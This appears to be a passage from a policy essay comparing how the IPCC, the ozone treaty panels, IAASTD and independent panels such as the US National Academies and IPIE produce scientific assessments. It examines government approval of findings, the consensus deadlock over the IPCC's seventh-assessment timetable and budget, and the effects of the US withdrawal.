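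The dispute continued at talks in Bonn the following June. Saudi Arabia rejected draft wording about the report's findings on emissions, and a source close to the talks said its delegation had questioned the evidence that 1.5°C was much better than 2°C, as AFP reported in Business Standard's *Saudi Arabia accused of nixing emissions mention at UN climate talks*. Saudi Arabia had already approved a summary that compared those two levels of warming in detail, and approval is supposed to prevent governments from disputing the findings later.

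Approval may still have made this behaviour more embarrassing. The four were isolated, and the Americans had to rely on a fine distinction between approving a text and endorsing it. But embarrassment constrains governments much less than Pachauri's phrase "full ownership" suggests. Governments that wanted to use the report didn't need the word "welcome" to do so. Within days of the report's release, Britain asked its climate advisers to reconsider its emissions target, and in June 2019 it set a legal target of net zero by 2050.

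Saudi Arabia, which had got the words "without additional abatement" into the 2023 summary, was no more deferential in 2026. At the Antalya conference its delegate, speaking for the Arab Group, complained about how the IPCC treated carbon capture and asked sarcastically whether the IPCC was "greenwashing", according to ABC Color's *Arabia Saudí cuestiona al grupo de expertos climáticos* (2026). Governments there also fought over when the IPCC should publish its next reports. A European Union official, Diana Acconcia, accused some governments of trying to undermine the science, according to Perry and Mivielle's *Fight over climate science intensifies at COP31*.

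The United States went furthest when President Donald Trump ordered American agencies on 7 January 2026 to withdraw from 66 international bodies and treaties. The list in Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the IPCC, IPBES and the climate treaty. A country has no formal way to leave the IPCC, so it leaves by no longer taking part or paying. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) reports that the United States had already stopped doing both. In March 2025 it missed a plenary for the first time since 1988, and it missed another that October. Fifty-five authors from American institutions are working on the next reports, but the US government will have no say in the wording.

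It would be unfair to blame approval for the American exit. An administration ready to leave the climate treaty itself would not have stayed because its predecessors had agreed to the wording of some findings. But the exit does show that the people who approve findings are the ones who feel ownership of them, and a new government can disown those findings as it can other commitments its predecessors made.

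### How the ozone panels work

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, is the best evidence that governments will use findings they have not approved. It requires its parties to reconsider its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years on the basis of scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene panels of experts to provide that information. There are now three panels, which cover the atmosphere, the effects of ultraviolet radiation on health and ecosystems, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals.

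Governments set the panels' questions and endorse their co-chairs. After outside review, authors and reviewers meet to go through the scientific assessment's executive summary. As in an IPCC approval session, participants may argue over wording, but they all take part as scientists and no delegation can block a sentence. The panels then present the results at the treaty's meetings. Delegates can question the panels and ask for further analysis, which the panels often provide within a year, but delegates can't edit the reports.

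The technology panel's committees include engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals. These engineers know whether a refrigerator or a fire extinguisher will work without the chemicals, knowledge that governments would struggle to get elsewhere. Their employers may also profit from the panel's conclusions, so the panel is more independent of governments than of industry.

In 1987 the parties had agreed only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by the end of the century. The first assessments under the treaty, in 1989, showed that chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising even if every country complied, and that industry could replace most CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. Two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. They strengthened the treaty several more times,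 and in 2016 they extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate.

*Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023) reports that the treaty has eliminated nearly 99% of ozone-destroying chemicals. The latest scientific assessment estimated that the 2016 amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) attributes the hole's size to unusual weather over Antarctica and reports that American government scientists still expect recovery by the 2070s.

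Governments sometimes treat findings as common ground without approving the wording. Under the ozone treaty, they take part by setting the questions and interrogating the authors, which is far less work than spending a week negotiating sentences.

### Was ozone just easier?

The usual reply is that ozone was an easier problem. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them could make money from the substitutes. Rich countries expected the health benefits to exceed the costs. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the switch. Peter Usher, who advised UNEP's director during the ozone talks, told Agrawala that climate change was political from the start, while ozone became political later.

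The treaty's rules also give governments less reason to obstruct findings. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every party. An oil exporter that keeps a finding out of an IPCC summary may weaken a climate decision that also needs its consent, but a chemical exporter that objects to an ozone report could still be outvoted on the limits.

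The history of methyl bromide supports this reply. Farmers used this ozone-destroying gas to fumigate soil, and developed countries were due to phase it out by 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers didn't want to give it up. In 2003 the parties failed to agree on how much to exempt, so they held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 and granted large exemptions. The expert panels had a harder time when the costs fell on a well-organised group in a powerful country. But the parties were fighting over exemptions, and the United States could ask for one without denying that methyl bromide damages the ozone layer.

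The oil exporters' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to welcome the IPCC's report in 2018, but two years earlier they had joined the consensus on hydrofluorocarbons after securing a temporary exemption for very hot countries. In 2026 the United States left the IPCC and IPBES, where it could block sentences in the summaries, but stayed in the ozone treaty, whose scientific reports it can't block. It probably stayed more because American chemical companies sell the newer refrigerants than because of any rule about assessments.

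The reply is therefore partly right. Nobody should expect an ozone-style panel on climate to have achieved the same results as on ozone. But if a government's reaction to a finding depends mostly on what it stands to lose, the case for approval is weaker too. The IPCC has had line-by-line approval throughout, yet the governments with the most to lose have kept resisting its findings.

### An approved assessment that few governments used

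The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) shows that government approval isn't enough to get findings used. The World Bank and the UN's food and agriculture agency started it to examine how farming research could reduce hunger and poverty. Around 400 experts worked on it. Governments held half the seats on its governing bureau, and groups such as companies, farmers' organisations and campaigners held the rest. Its director, Robert Watson, had previously chaired the IPCC and co-chaired the board of the Millennium Assessment.

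The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development argued that farming could not carry on as before. It strongly emphasized small farmers and ecological methods and was cautious about genetically modified crops. The biotechnology companies taking part withdrew before the end, complaining of bias. In April 2008 governments met in Johannesburg to approve the summaries. Fifty-eight eventually approved them, but the United States, Canada and Australia did not fully approve the main summary and recorded their reservations.

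Campaigners for small farmers have cited the assessment, but it had little visible effect on the World Bank, which had sponsored it, or on the farm policies of the large exporters. The 58 governments that approved the text also did little with it, which the ownership argument doesn't explain. Its defenders could point to the lack of approval from important governments, but that would explain at most the response of the three dissenters.

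A likelier explanation is that no pending decision depended on the report, since there was no treaty on farming research with a meeting due the next year. The most disputed questions were also about what kind of farming people should want, and governments that disagree about that can each approve a carefully balanced paragraph without changing their policies.

### What research on influence finds

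The most thorough comparative study is *Global Environmental Assessments: Information and Influence* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson. Its cases include climate change, acid rain in Europe, sea-level rise in Maine and Hawaii, and seasonal forecasts for farmers in Zimbabwe. The editors concluded that most assessments have less influence than their organisers hope. Those that do have influence usually work slowly, by changing which problems people notice and which options they consider.

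The editors also concluded that an assessment's influence comes more from the process than from the finished report. People are more likely to use findings when they have helped choose the questions and could test the answers against what they know. Frank Biermann's chapter on India, for example, links doubts about global assessments to Indian experts' limited role in them.

This is good evidence that governments prefer findings they had a part in, but much weaker evidence that they must approve findings before they will use them. A Zimbabwean farmer who discusses a rainfall forecast with the forecaster may come to trust it without having a veto over its wording. The book also isn't an independent check on the credibility, legitimacy and relevance scheme, because Cash and Clark helped devise that scheme and the same Harvard project produced both. Agrawala's history of the IPCC came out of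 that project too.

### How much five cases can show

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Assessment | Governments approve the summary line by line | Regular treaty decisions that need it | Likely cost of acting on it | Use by governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Yes | Yes | Very high | Cited in treaty decisions; some governments resist |
| Ozone panels | No | Yes | Moderate | Limits tightened repeatedly |
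| Millennium Ecosystem Assessment | No | Few | High | Little direct use at first |
| IPBES | Yes | Yes | High | Cited in the 2022 biodiversity targets |
| IAASTD | Yes, with three partial dissents | No | High | Little |

The ozone panels are a clear counterexample to the claim that governments must approve findings before they will use them. IAASTD likewise refutes the claim that approval is always enough to get findings used. The table can't show how much approval helps on average, because five cases that differ in subject, cost, age and funding would fit many explanations. Regular treaty decisions match the pattern of use better than approval does.

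Simple comparisons of assessments with and without government approval can also mislead. Governments insist on approving the text when they expect the findings to hurt them, and they may be reluctant to use such findings anyway, so approval could look useless even if it helped. With IPBES, a comparison could instead overstate the effect of approval, because governments created the panel when they were already becoming more interested in biodiversity.

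The dispute over UNEP's overshoot report avoids some of these difficulties, because the same governments were discussing the same subject at the same conference. It suggests that on a costly subject, a report without government review is easier to keep out of a decision. But the IPCC differs from UNEP in its reputation and its long relationship with the treaty, as well as in its approval procedure. A better test would count how often treaty decisions draw on IPCC sentences that governments approved and how often they draw on the IPCC's chapters, both of which the International Court of Justice has used.

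## The cost of needing every government's agreement

The governments that argue over sentences in an IPCC summary must also agree on the outline of each report, the budget and the publication dates. They make these decisions by consensus too, so a few determined governments can delay a report years before there is any text to approve. Since January 2024 the members have failed to agree on when to publish the main reports of the seventh assessment, and in October 2026 the dispute nearly left the IPCC without a budget for the next year.

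### One objection is enough

The plenary makes decisions the same way it approves the wording of a summary, when no member maintains an objection. Delegations that didn't attend or left early can't object, so in practice the rule requires the consent of everyone still in the room.

Some simple arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose each of n members has the same chance p of blocking a proposal, whatever the others do. The proposal then passes with probability

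(1 − p)^n

If each of 195 members independently has a 1% chance of blocking a proposal, the chance that it passes is 0.99^195, or about 14%. On average about two members would object, and one objection is enough to block it. If each member's chance of blocking falls to 0.1%, the proposal passes about 82% of the time. For an even chance of success, each member must block no more than about one proposal in 280. Under a two-thirds majority rule, such proposals would almost never fail, because 66 governments would have to vote against them.

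Real governments don't decide independently. If the 195 members formed 20 groups and each group always acted together, a 1% chance of each group blocking would let 82% of proposals through. The chair can also change the proposal, a delegation can drop its objection in return for something else, and few governments like to be the last one objecting. All this makes agreement more likely than the formula suggests. But the formula also treats each proposal as independent of the last, whereas a government that objects because of its interests will probably object again at the next meeting.

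### Six meetings without a date

Governments disagree about when to publish the seventh assessment's three main reports, one from each working group. One group of governments wants all three published in time for the next "global stocktake", a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement, which ends in November 2028. A smaller group wants the reports on impacts and emissions delayed until 2029.

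Carbon Brief's *Q&A* shows that in earlier cycles the members settled the dates within two years. The table uses dates from the *Q&A*, and its last column gives the time from the start of each cycle to the last of the three main reports.

| Assessment | Start of cycle | Time taken to agree dates | Time to last main report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | 7 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | February 1992 | 1 year 4 months | 3 years 10 months |
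| Third | September 1997 | 1 year 1 month | 3 years 6 months |
| Fourth | April 2002 | 1 year 8 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Fifth | April 2008 | 1 year 5 months | 6 years |
| Sixth | October 2015 | 1 year 11 months | 6 years 6 months |
| Seventh | July 2023 | No agreement after 3 years 4 months | 5 years 2 months, if governments accept the scientists' latest proposal |

In Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed to publish the synthesis report in 2029, but not when to publish the three main reports. They failed again to agree on those dates in Sofia that summer. In Hangzhou in February 2025, they agreed on the outlines of the three reports, which allowed the search for authors to begin, but they still didn't set dates. That meeting ran over by more than 30 hours. Many delegations from small islands and the poorest countries had gone home before the final decisions, according to Carbon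 Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*.

In Lima that October, co-chairs of the working groups offered a compromise with longer review periods, but this failed too. Governments would have approved the report on impacts in July 2028 and the one on emissions in September.

The authors kept working because governments approved the plans one year at a time. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, told Carbon Brief that this had caused no trouble so far because the rival timetables didn't diverge until 2027. After that, author meetings and reviews would happen at different times depending on the timetable. The 2027 budget had to cover those meetings, so Skea wanted a decision by the end of 2026.

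At the next session, in Bangkok in March 2026, Skea left the timetable off the provisional agenda because he saw no sign that governments would change their positions. Nine countries, including Saudi Arabia, India, China and Kenya, called for a discussion, and members spent much of the first day deciding to add the item to the agenda. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) notes that some governments with little money had skipped the meeting because the timetable wasn't on the agenda, and others had sent delegates with no mandate to negotiate it.

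The members then failed to agree even on how to prepare for the next discussion, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026). Skea proposed that the secretariat write a paper setting out the options, but India, Russia and Saudi Arabia preferred a task group. China, Brazil and Kenya joined them in supporting a compromise that included a task group, but 11 countries, most of them European, rejected it. Skea then removed the task group, and at least 17 other countries rejected that version. The session ended without a decision on the timetable.

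Both sides had used their power to block. Germany also blocked the official report of the Lima meeting because it wanted a clearer record of who had disagreed. Saudi Arabia opposed a French request to record everything delegates had said.

Governments met in Addis Ababa in October to choose between four timetables, by Skea's count. Two would have finished all three reports before the stocktake, and the others would have delayed the reports on impacts and emissions until 2029. Asianet Newsable (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus as supporters of the 2029 date. Zambia suggested keeping to 2028 but avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support. The meeting overran, and delegates from small countries again had flights to catch. On 16 October Skea suspended the session without an agreed timetable or budget.

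UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock* reports that nearly 120 of the assessment's 664 authors responded with an open letter. They promised to continue their work and warned that an assessment can't serve its purpose if it appears after the decisions it is meant to inform.

Governments resumed the session online on 1 December. Early on 4 December they agreed on a 2027 budget but deferred the dates to their next in-person meeting, in Singapore in March 2027, according to Down To Earth (2026). The budget is about 10 million Swiss francs. A French diplomatic source quoted in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* said the opponents of 2028 had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work. They gave up when China joined a broad coalition against them.

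They may not have given up completely. UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч* (2026) reports that governments put off funding for some of the meetings needed to prepare the main reports. Skea's deadline is also about to pass, which makes 2028 harder to meet even if everyone accepts it in Singapore.

### Before or after the 2028 review

Supporters of 2028 can point to the first stocktake, which ended in 2023. Bill Hare, who runs the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors took part in the stocktake's workshops and pushed back when governments made arguments the evidence didn't support. In the stocktake's closing decision, governments invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with the next one. Under its own principles, the IPCC should also coordinate its sessions with related international meetings as far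 as possible.

Opponents of a fast schedule argue that it shuts people out. Researchers in developing countries find it harder to get their work into journals, so a later deadline for citing studies would let in more of it. Overlapping reviews heavily burden a government with few climate officials. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's contact for the IPCC, said the timetable didn't give developing countries enough time to do research, publish it and comment properly. Saudi Arabia and Russia add that the IPCC has a wider purpose than supplying the stocktake.

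The complaint about speed is partly justified. The table shows that the latest version of the timetable is ten months shorter than the fifth assessment and about as long as the fourth, although Luxembourg said the proposed timetable wasn't rushed by comparison with the fifth. On the other hand, the sixth assessment included three special reports and overlapped with a pandemic, while the seventh has only one special report.

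The motives are probably mixed. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the comments about inclusion were legitimate. The Least Developed Countries, a negotiating group of the world's poorest states, want the reports in time for 2028, which counts heavily against the oil exporters. These countries have some of the smallest research budgets and delegations, so they should gain most from a slower schedule if the argument is right. Kenya's case is harder to dismiss. Its delegates asked for resources as well as time at the November climate conference in Antalya, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026).

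Extra funding might help these countries more than another year would. In Addis Ababa governments discussed paying for two delegates from each developing country instead of one, which the secretariat estimated could raise the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter. The proposal could have addressed one of the complaints behind the deadlock over the budget and timetable, but it went no further because governments couldn't agree on either.

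Meeting the 2028 date would also achieve less than its supporters sometimes imply. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that the date was already "kind of late". The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so the reports on impacts and emissions would arrive in time only for the final political phase. If the reports miss the stocktake altogether, governments would lose the most authoritative update, but they could still cite UNEP, the International Energy Agency and the IPCC's previous assessment.

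### What the American exit costs

The United States has been the IPCC's largest donor. It supplied 53.4 million of the 177.2 million Swiss francs paid into the trust fund between 1989 and June 2025, or 30% (IPCC, 2025). It gave 1.4 million of the 5.3 million francs paid in 2024, and nothing in the first half of 2025.

Total contributions for 2025 were 3.8 million francs, according to a paper that the secretariat of the IPCC (2026) prepared for the Bangkok session. They had fallen by about 1.5 million, almost exactly the amount of the missing American contribution. But the IPCC spent 6.9 million that year, and the American money would have covered less than half of the 3.1 million shortfall. Spending had already exceeded income in 2024, when the United States was still paying.

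The IPCC had 14.7 million francs left in its fund at the start of 2026. The secretariat calculated that if contributions stayed at the 2025 level and all meetings took place in person, the fund would be empty by the end of 2028, before the assessment was complete. Contributions of 5.8 million francs a year would be enough to finish the cycle. Moving every meeting online from 2027 would also be enough, but most of the fund pays for people from developing countries and former communist economies to attend, and they would lose the chance to take part in person. An approved budget allows the IPCC to spend money but doesn't oblige any government to contribute. By June 2026 the IPCC had received only 19% of that year's approved budget, its deputy secretary said in remarks reported by PINA, a Pacific news service.

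The sums are small for governments, and Skea told Inside Climate News that he had no "existential angst" about them (*Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*). The United States also paid nothing in 2017, but Britain, Sweden, Switzerland and others gave more, and total contributions rose slightly. Sweden has promised to increase its contribution by 150% this time.

A government's power to block doesn't depend on what it pays. Saudi Arabia has given the trust fund 16,500 francs since 1989, and India doesn't appear on the list of donors.

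The exit has affected funding more than authorship. American scientists make up about 8% of the authors of the seventh assessment. Skea told AFP, in an interview carried by SpaceDaily, that nearly 50 of them attended an authors' meeting in December 2025. They could take part without their government because American organisations with observer status at the IPCC had nominated them and American philanthropies paid for their travel.

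The management of the emissions report was disrupted more. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept one of its two co-chairs, NASA's chief scientist Katherine Calvin, from going to Hangzhou, and halted the work of a unit that supported the group, according to Today Headline's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key IPCC Climate Report Meeting*. The IPCC's 2025 budget added about 900,000 francs for a support unit in Malaysia, funded by Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden, along with earlier American contributions.

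### Delay and narrowing

In all these disputes, no government changed a scientific finding. Authors kept reading studies and drafting chapters, and the governments that wanted 2029 had no say in the drafts' content. But a government that dislikes a conclusion can gain a lot by delaying it until after the decision it bears on. Delay is also easier to defend in public than tampering with the text, since there is nearly always a reasonable argument for taking more time.

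The IPCC has been much better at finishing texts than at agreeing on these dates. Skea told AFP that governments have only once, in 1995, failed to approve a summary at the planned session and carried it over to the next. Part of the reason may be that delegates can qualify a sentence or move a detail into a footnote until nobody objects, but careful wording can't settle a disagreement over whether a report should come out before November 2028.

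Governments can also narrow an assessment when they negotiate its outline. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reports that Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, complained after the Hangzhou meeting that key terms in the working documents, including "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement", had been challenged and some replaced or deleted. An outline contains no findings, so nobody can show that such an edit falsified one. Authors can still write about fossil fuels, but they have less reason to cover the subject at length if governments didn't ask for it.

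Governments can have a reasonable case for narrowing a report. At the same meeting, a few countries led by Saudi Arabia wanted a report on methods of counting carbon removal to cover adding alkaline substances to seawater, which might help the ocean absorb carbon dioxide. Most governments thought it was too early to raise the profile of a technique with poorly understood side effects, according to PINA. The disagreement delayed the outline by eight months.

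### Ways round the veto

The most direct remedy is to vote. The IPCC's principles require members to make every effort to reach consensus, but if consensus proves impossible on a procedural matter, they can vote under the World Meteorological Organization's general regulations. The IPCC already elects its chair by ballot. A publication date looks like a procedural matter, so governments may not need a new rule to settle this one. But the plenary itself has to judge that consensus is impossible, and governments that expect to lose a vote can insist on more talks.

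Voting would erode some of the goodwill that consensus is supposed to create. India, Russia and Saudi Arabia could say that others had imposed the timetable on them. They would also keep their veto over the summary, so they could retaliate during line-by-line approval, when authors have the least time. A majority can also delay or narrow a report. A two-thirds threshold would guard against narrow wins, and Hare thinks most countries favour 2028, but many members have never said what they want.

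A fixed calendar would avoid a new argument in every cycle. Governments could decide once that the main reports must appear, for example, a year before each stocktake. Everyone would know the deadline early, including researchers in poorer countries who need to plan their publications. But the IPCC would lose flexibility. The sixth assessment took six and a half years, so fitting that much work into a five-year cycle would mean shorter reports or fewer of them. Saudi Arabia, India and Russia have asked for nearly the opposite, a rule that "external factors" should not affect the timing of reports.

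Governments could instead let the scientists who run the working groups set the timetable. These scientists know how long the drafting will take, and governments would still control the outline, comment on the drafts and approve the summary. But the timetable also determines how long officials have to read the drafts, and scientists may underestimate the time officials need. India has already complained that the IPCC's leaders are the inflexible ones, and it would trust them less if they could overrule it on the dates. Guaranteeing a minimum review period and never holding two reviews at once would answer much of this objection.

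None of these changes would achieve much if a few governments could still withhold the budget. The simplest protection is a rule that the budget planned a year earlier takes effect unless governments agree on another. The IPCC has done this before, telling governments in December 2024 that it would use a provisional budget for 2025 until the plenary next met (IPCC 2024). Skea mentioned such a precedent to the executive committee when members worried about money for 2027 (IPCC 2026). Governments would lose some control over spending, though they could still refuse to contribute.

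The best combination is probably a fixed calendar that the scientists can adjust within limits, with a budget that continues by default. Governments would still decide what the IPCC studies and approve what its summaries say, but they could no longer delay a report by refusing to set a date. This would be hard to introduce at the IPCC now, because changing its rules also requires consensus. In Bangkok, the members couldn't agree whether their review of the rules had finished or just begun. It would be easier for governments founding a new panel, because they can choose its voting rules before they know which of them will want to delay its reports.

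## Independent expert panels and how they work

Experts already assess some subjects without a plenary of governments. The US National Academies answer one question at a time, usually for a government agency that pays for the study. A team of climate scientists recalculates some of the IPCC's main numbers every year. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) is a charity that scientists founded to study threats such as disinformation. No government approves the text in any of these cases, though the Academies and the climate team rely heavily on public money.

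### A study by the US National Academies

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private non-profit institutions that advise the United States under a charter from Congress. About 6,000 experts volunteer for their projects each year, according to their *Principles and practices that guide our work*.

A study typically begins when a federal agency wants a question answered. The agency and the Academies' staff draw up a "statement of task", which sets the study's questions, length and cost. According to the National Academy of Engineering, one of the three institutions, a committee of the governing board must approve this statement, often changes it and occasionally turns the study down. The sponsor has more influence at this stage than at any later one. An agency can leave an awkward question out of the task, and reviewers will later check that the report stays within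 it.

The Academies then look for committee members. Sponsors may nominate people, but the president of the National Academy of Sciences makes the final decision, according to an archived National Academies page. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives.

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) excludes anyone with a financial interest that the committee's work could directly and predictably affect. Shares worth $15,000 or more count, including a spouse's, as does a current job or consulting contract with an affected company. The Academies can make an exception only if they can't find anyone available with the necessary expertise and no conflict, and they must then publish the conflict.

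Members must also disclose relevant ties from the past five years and anything they published in that time that takes a position on a central issue. These disclosures reveal more about people's convictions than a form about shares and salaries does. Strong opinions don't disqualify someone who is still open to changing them, but the Academies may add a member with contrasting views. A sponsoring agency's own staff can serve only if they bring unique expertise and have no part in the related policy. This rule often allows scientists at government laboratories to serve but excludes senior officials who make policy.

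The committee gathers most of its evidence in public and deliberates in private. Once all the members are satisfied with the draft, it goes to outside reviewers whose names they don't know. The National Academies ask these reviewers whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. The committee has to respond to the comments but doesn't have to accept them, and one or two outside experts judge whether its responses are good enough. The sponsor can't see the report until the review is over, and even then it can't suggest changes.

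The Academies name the reviewers on publication but never release their comments. Keeping the comments secret probably makes reviewers more candid. It also prevents outsiders from checking the review, as they did with the IPCC's review after its glacier error.

Critics have found conflicts of interest despite the screening. Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, reports an advocacy group's finding that one in five members of 21 committees had direct ties to industries with a stake in the outcome. POGO (2021), a watchdog group, examined a 14-member committee and found two members with disclosed conflicts and seven with undisclosed ties. Three months after the Academies' current policy took effect, POGO was still asking them to fix it.

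The Academies can also start a study themselves. In late July 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to rescind its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding gave the EPA the authority to regulate them. The Academies responded with a fast study led by Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton. According to *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (Zhang, 2025), the Academies paid for the study from two of their endowments.

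To save time, the committee held no public meetings, but it asked the public what to read. People suggested more than 600 articles, according to Legal Planet's *The National Academies school the Trump administration on gold standard science* (2025). Fifteen experts reviewed the draft. E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* reports that the authors and reviewers included former Trump administration officials and researchers with ties to the fossil fuel industry.

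The 137-page report came out on 17 September, about seven weeks after the EPA's proposal and five days before the public comment deadline. The committee concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it was now stronger. The EPA later rescinded the finding.

### An annual update of the IPCC's numbers

The IPCC's figures start to go out of date as soon as it publishes them, and the next assessment may be seven years away. In 2023 a group of scientists, many of them IPCC authors, began updating the most important figures every year. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) is the fourth update.

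The team covers twelve sets of indicators, from emissions to sea level, using more than 40 global datasets. It follows the methods that the IPCC assessed in its last report, changing them only where new data or improved techniques require it. The team submitted the latest edition, which covers the period up to the end of 2025, to a scientific journal on 14 April 2026. The journal opened it for discussion nine days later, and three outside scientists reviewed it. It came out on 11 June, less than six months after the end of the period it covers.

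The table compares some of its results with those in the IPCC's sixth assessment.

| Measure | IPCC's sixth assessment | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Warming caused by people, ten-year average | 1.07°C (2010–2019) | 1.24°C (2016–2025) |
| Rate at which the Earth gains heat, in watts per square metre | 0.79 (2006–2018) | 1.12 (2013–2025) |
| Carbon dioxide that people can still emit for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C | 500 billion tonnes from 2020 | 130 billion tonnes from 2026 |
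| Sea-level rise since 1901 | 20.2 cm by 2018 | 23.0 cm by 2025 |
| Days of marine heatwave per year | 36 (2007–2016) | 58 (2016–2025) |

Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and was increasing by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, it would rise the remaining 0.13°C and pass 1.5°C in about spring 2030, just under five years from the middle of 2025. Earth System Science Data (2026), the journal that published the update, also puts this about four years away.

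The carbon budget for 1.5°C will run out sooner. People emitted about 43 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, so 130 billion tonnes would last three years. (The budget runs out before warming reaches the limit because it has to leave room for warming from other gases.)

The carbon budget has shrunk by 370 billion tonnes since 2020, and about 100 billion of that comes from a change of method, the use of new models and scenarios. The scientists made this adjustment and explained it in the paper. In an IPCC summary, they would have needed governments' approval to mention it.

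The team also compares global emissions calculated by the IPCC's method with the totals from countries' own inventories, a comparison many governments may not welcome. For 2023, the IPCC's method gives the equivalent of 56.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the inventories add up to 45.7 billion. Most of the gap arises because governments take credit for extra forest growth on managed land, even when the cause is more carbon dioxide in the air. This is a difference in definition and doesn't imply cheating, but Forster and colleagues add that inventories also tend to underestimate methane.

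More than 70 scientists at 56 institutions in 17 countries worked on the 2026 edition, according to EU Reporter's *Climate change*. Some of them work for government bodies such as NASA and Britain's Met Office. Since 2026 the European Union has paid to produce the indicators through its Copernicus programme, which contracted the University of Leeds to coordinate them. The indicators are therefore independent of governments only in the sense that no government approves the text.

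### A charity that scientists founded

The IPIE launched publicly in May 2023 at a Nobel Prize meeting in Washington, with more than 200 affiliated experts. Wikipedia's *International Panel on the Information Environment* now gives the number as over 250, from 55 countries. The IPIE is a registered charity in Zurich, governed by a board of trustees. Its scientific panels study subjects such as children's use of social media, standards for auditing AI systems, and information about climate science.

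Private foundations provide much of the IPIE's money. Its *Transparency & Accountability* names Carnegie, Ford, Knight and Oak as the largest donors, gives each funder's share, and describes a yearly outside audit. A single grant can matter a great deal to such an organisation. In December 2024 the IPIE (2024) announced policy fellowships, a global summit and a new panel on digital literacy, all partly funded by a $750,000 grant from the Knight Foundation.

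The IPIE publishes long reports for experts and shorter summaries for policymakers, much as the IPCC does. *Information Integrity about Climate Science* (2025), by 14 authors including Elbeyi and Bruhn Jensen, reviewed 300 studies from the previous decade and concluded that companies, governments and political parties deliberately spread misleading claims about climate change. Digital Watch's *Social media owners, politicians, and governments top threats to online news trust* describes another IPIE report, based on a survey of 412 experts, that listed politicians and governments among the main threats to trustworthy news online.

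Four outside experts reviewed the climate report, and everyone involved declared their interests. But two of the reviewers, Timmons Roberts and Jennifer Jacquet, were editing a book on the obstruction of climate policy with Carlos Milani, one of the report's authors. They knew the subject and may have been tough on the draft. Even so, the Academies' fast study had a better safeguard, because its authors and reviewers included people one might expect to resist its conclusion.

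### Speed, cost, countries and use

| | National Academies | Annual climate indicators | IPIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to publish | 7 weeks for the fast study; 20 months for a recent study of extreme weather | Under 6 months from the end of the data | 2025 climate report covered studies up to that year |
| Money | Mostly federal agencies, with some donors and endowments | Research grants and an EU contract | Mostly foundations |
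| Countries represented | Works mainly for one | 17 | 55 |
| Governments' involvement with the results | Agencies commission studies; the EPA must consider the Academies' advice | EU pays for the updates | Advice to the OECD, events at the G20 |

The costs are hard to compare fairly. The Academies' operating arm spent $189 million in 2025, but that covers many studies and includes grants it passes on to others. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), another body of scholars, is a better guide to what a small global panel needs. IPSP's *Partnership and funding* gives the panel's budget as €1.5 million, rising to €2.5 million by 2027. The IPCC spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025, when its authors had only begun drafting. Experts at all these bodies give much of their time without extra pay, so universities and research institutes bear a large part of the cost.

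The evidence that governments use these panels' work is much weaker than for the IPCC or the ozone panels. A federal agency that commissions a study presumably wants the answer, and the European Union is unlikely to pay for indicators it has no use for. Forster and Western (2026) quote an editor's statement that the indicators are highly relevant to climate negotiations, but this is an opinion and doesn't show that any negotiator used them. The IPIE has sent recommendations to the OECD and taken part in G20 events, which shows that it can get officials to listen but not that any government has changed a policy as a result.

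### The case for leaving governments out

The argument for independent panels is that they can publish in time for a decision, because they don't have to wait for governments to agree on an outline, a date or the wording. They can also report what governments would rather not hear, because no government can veto a finding. By this argument, a government that wants sound advice quickly should ask an independent panel.

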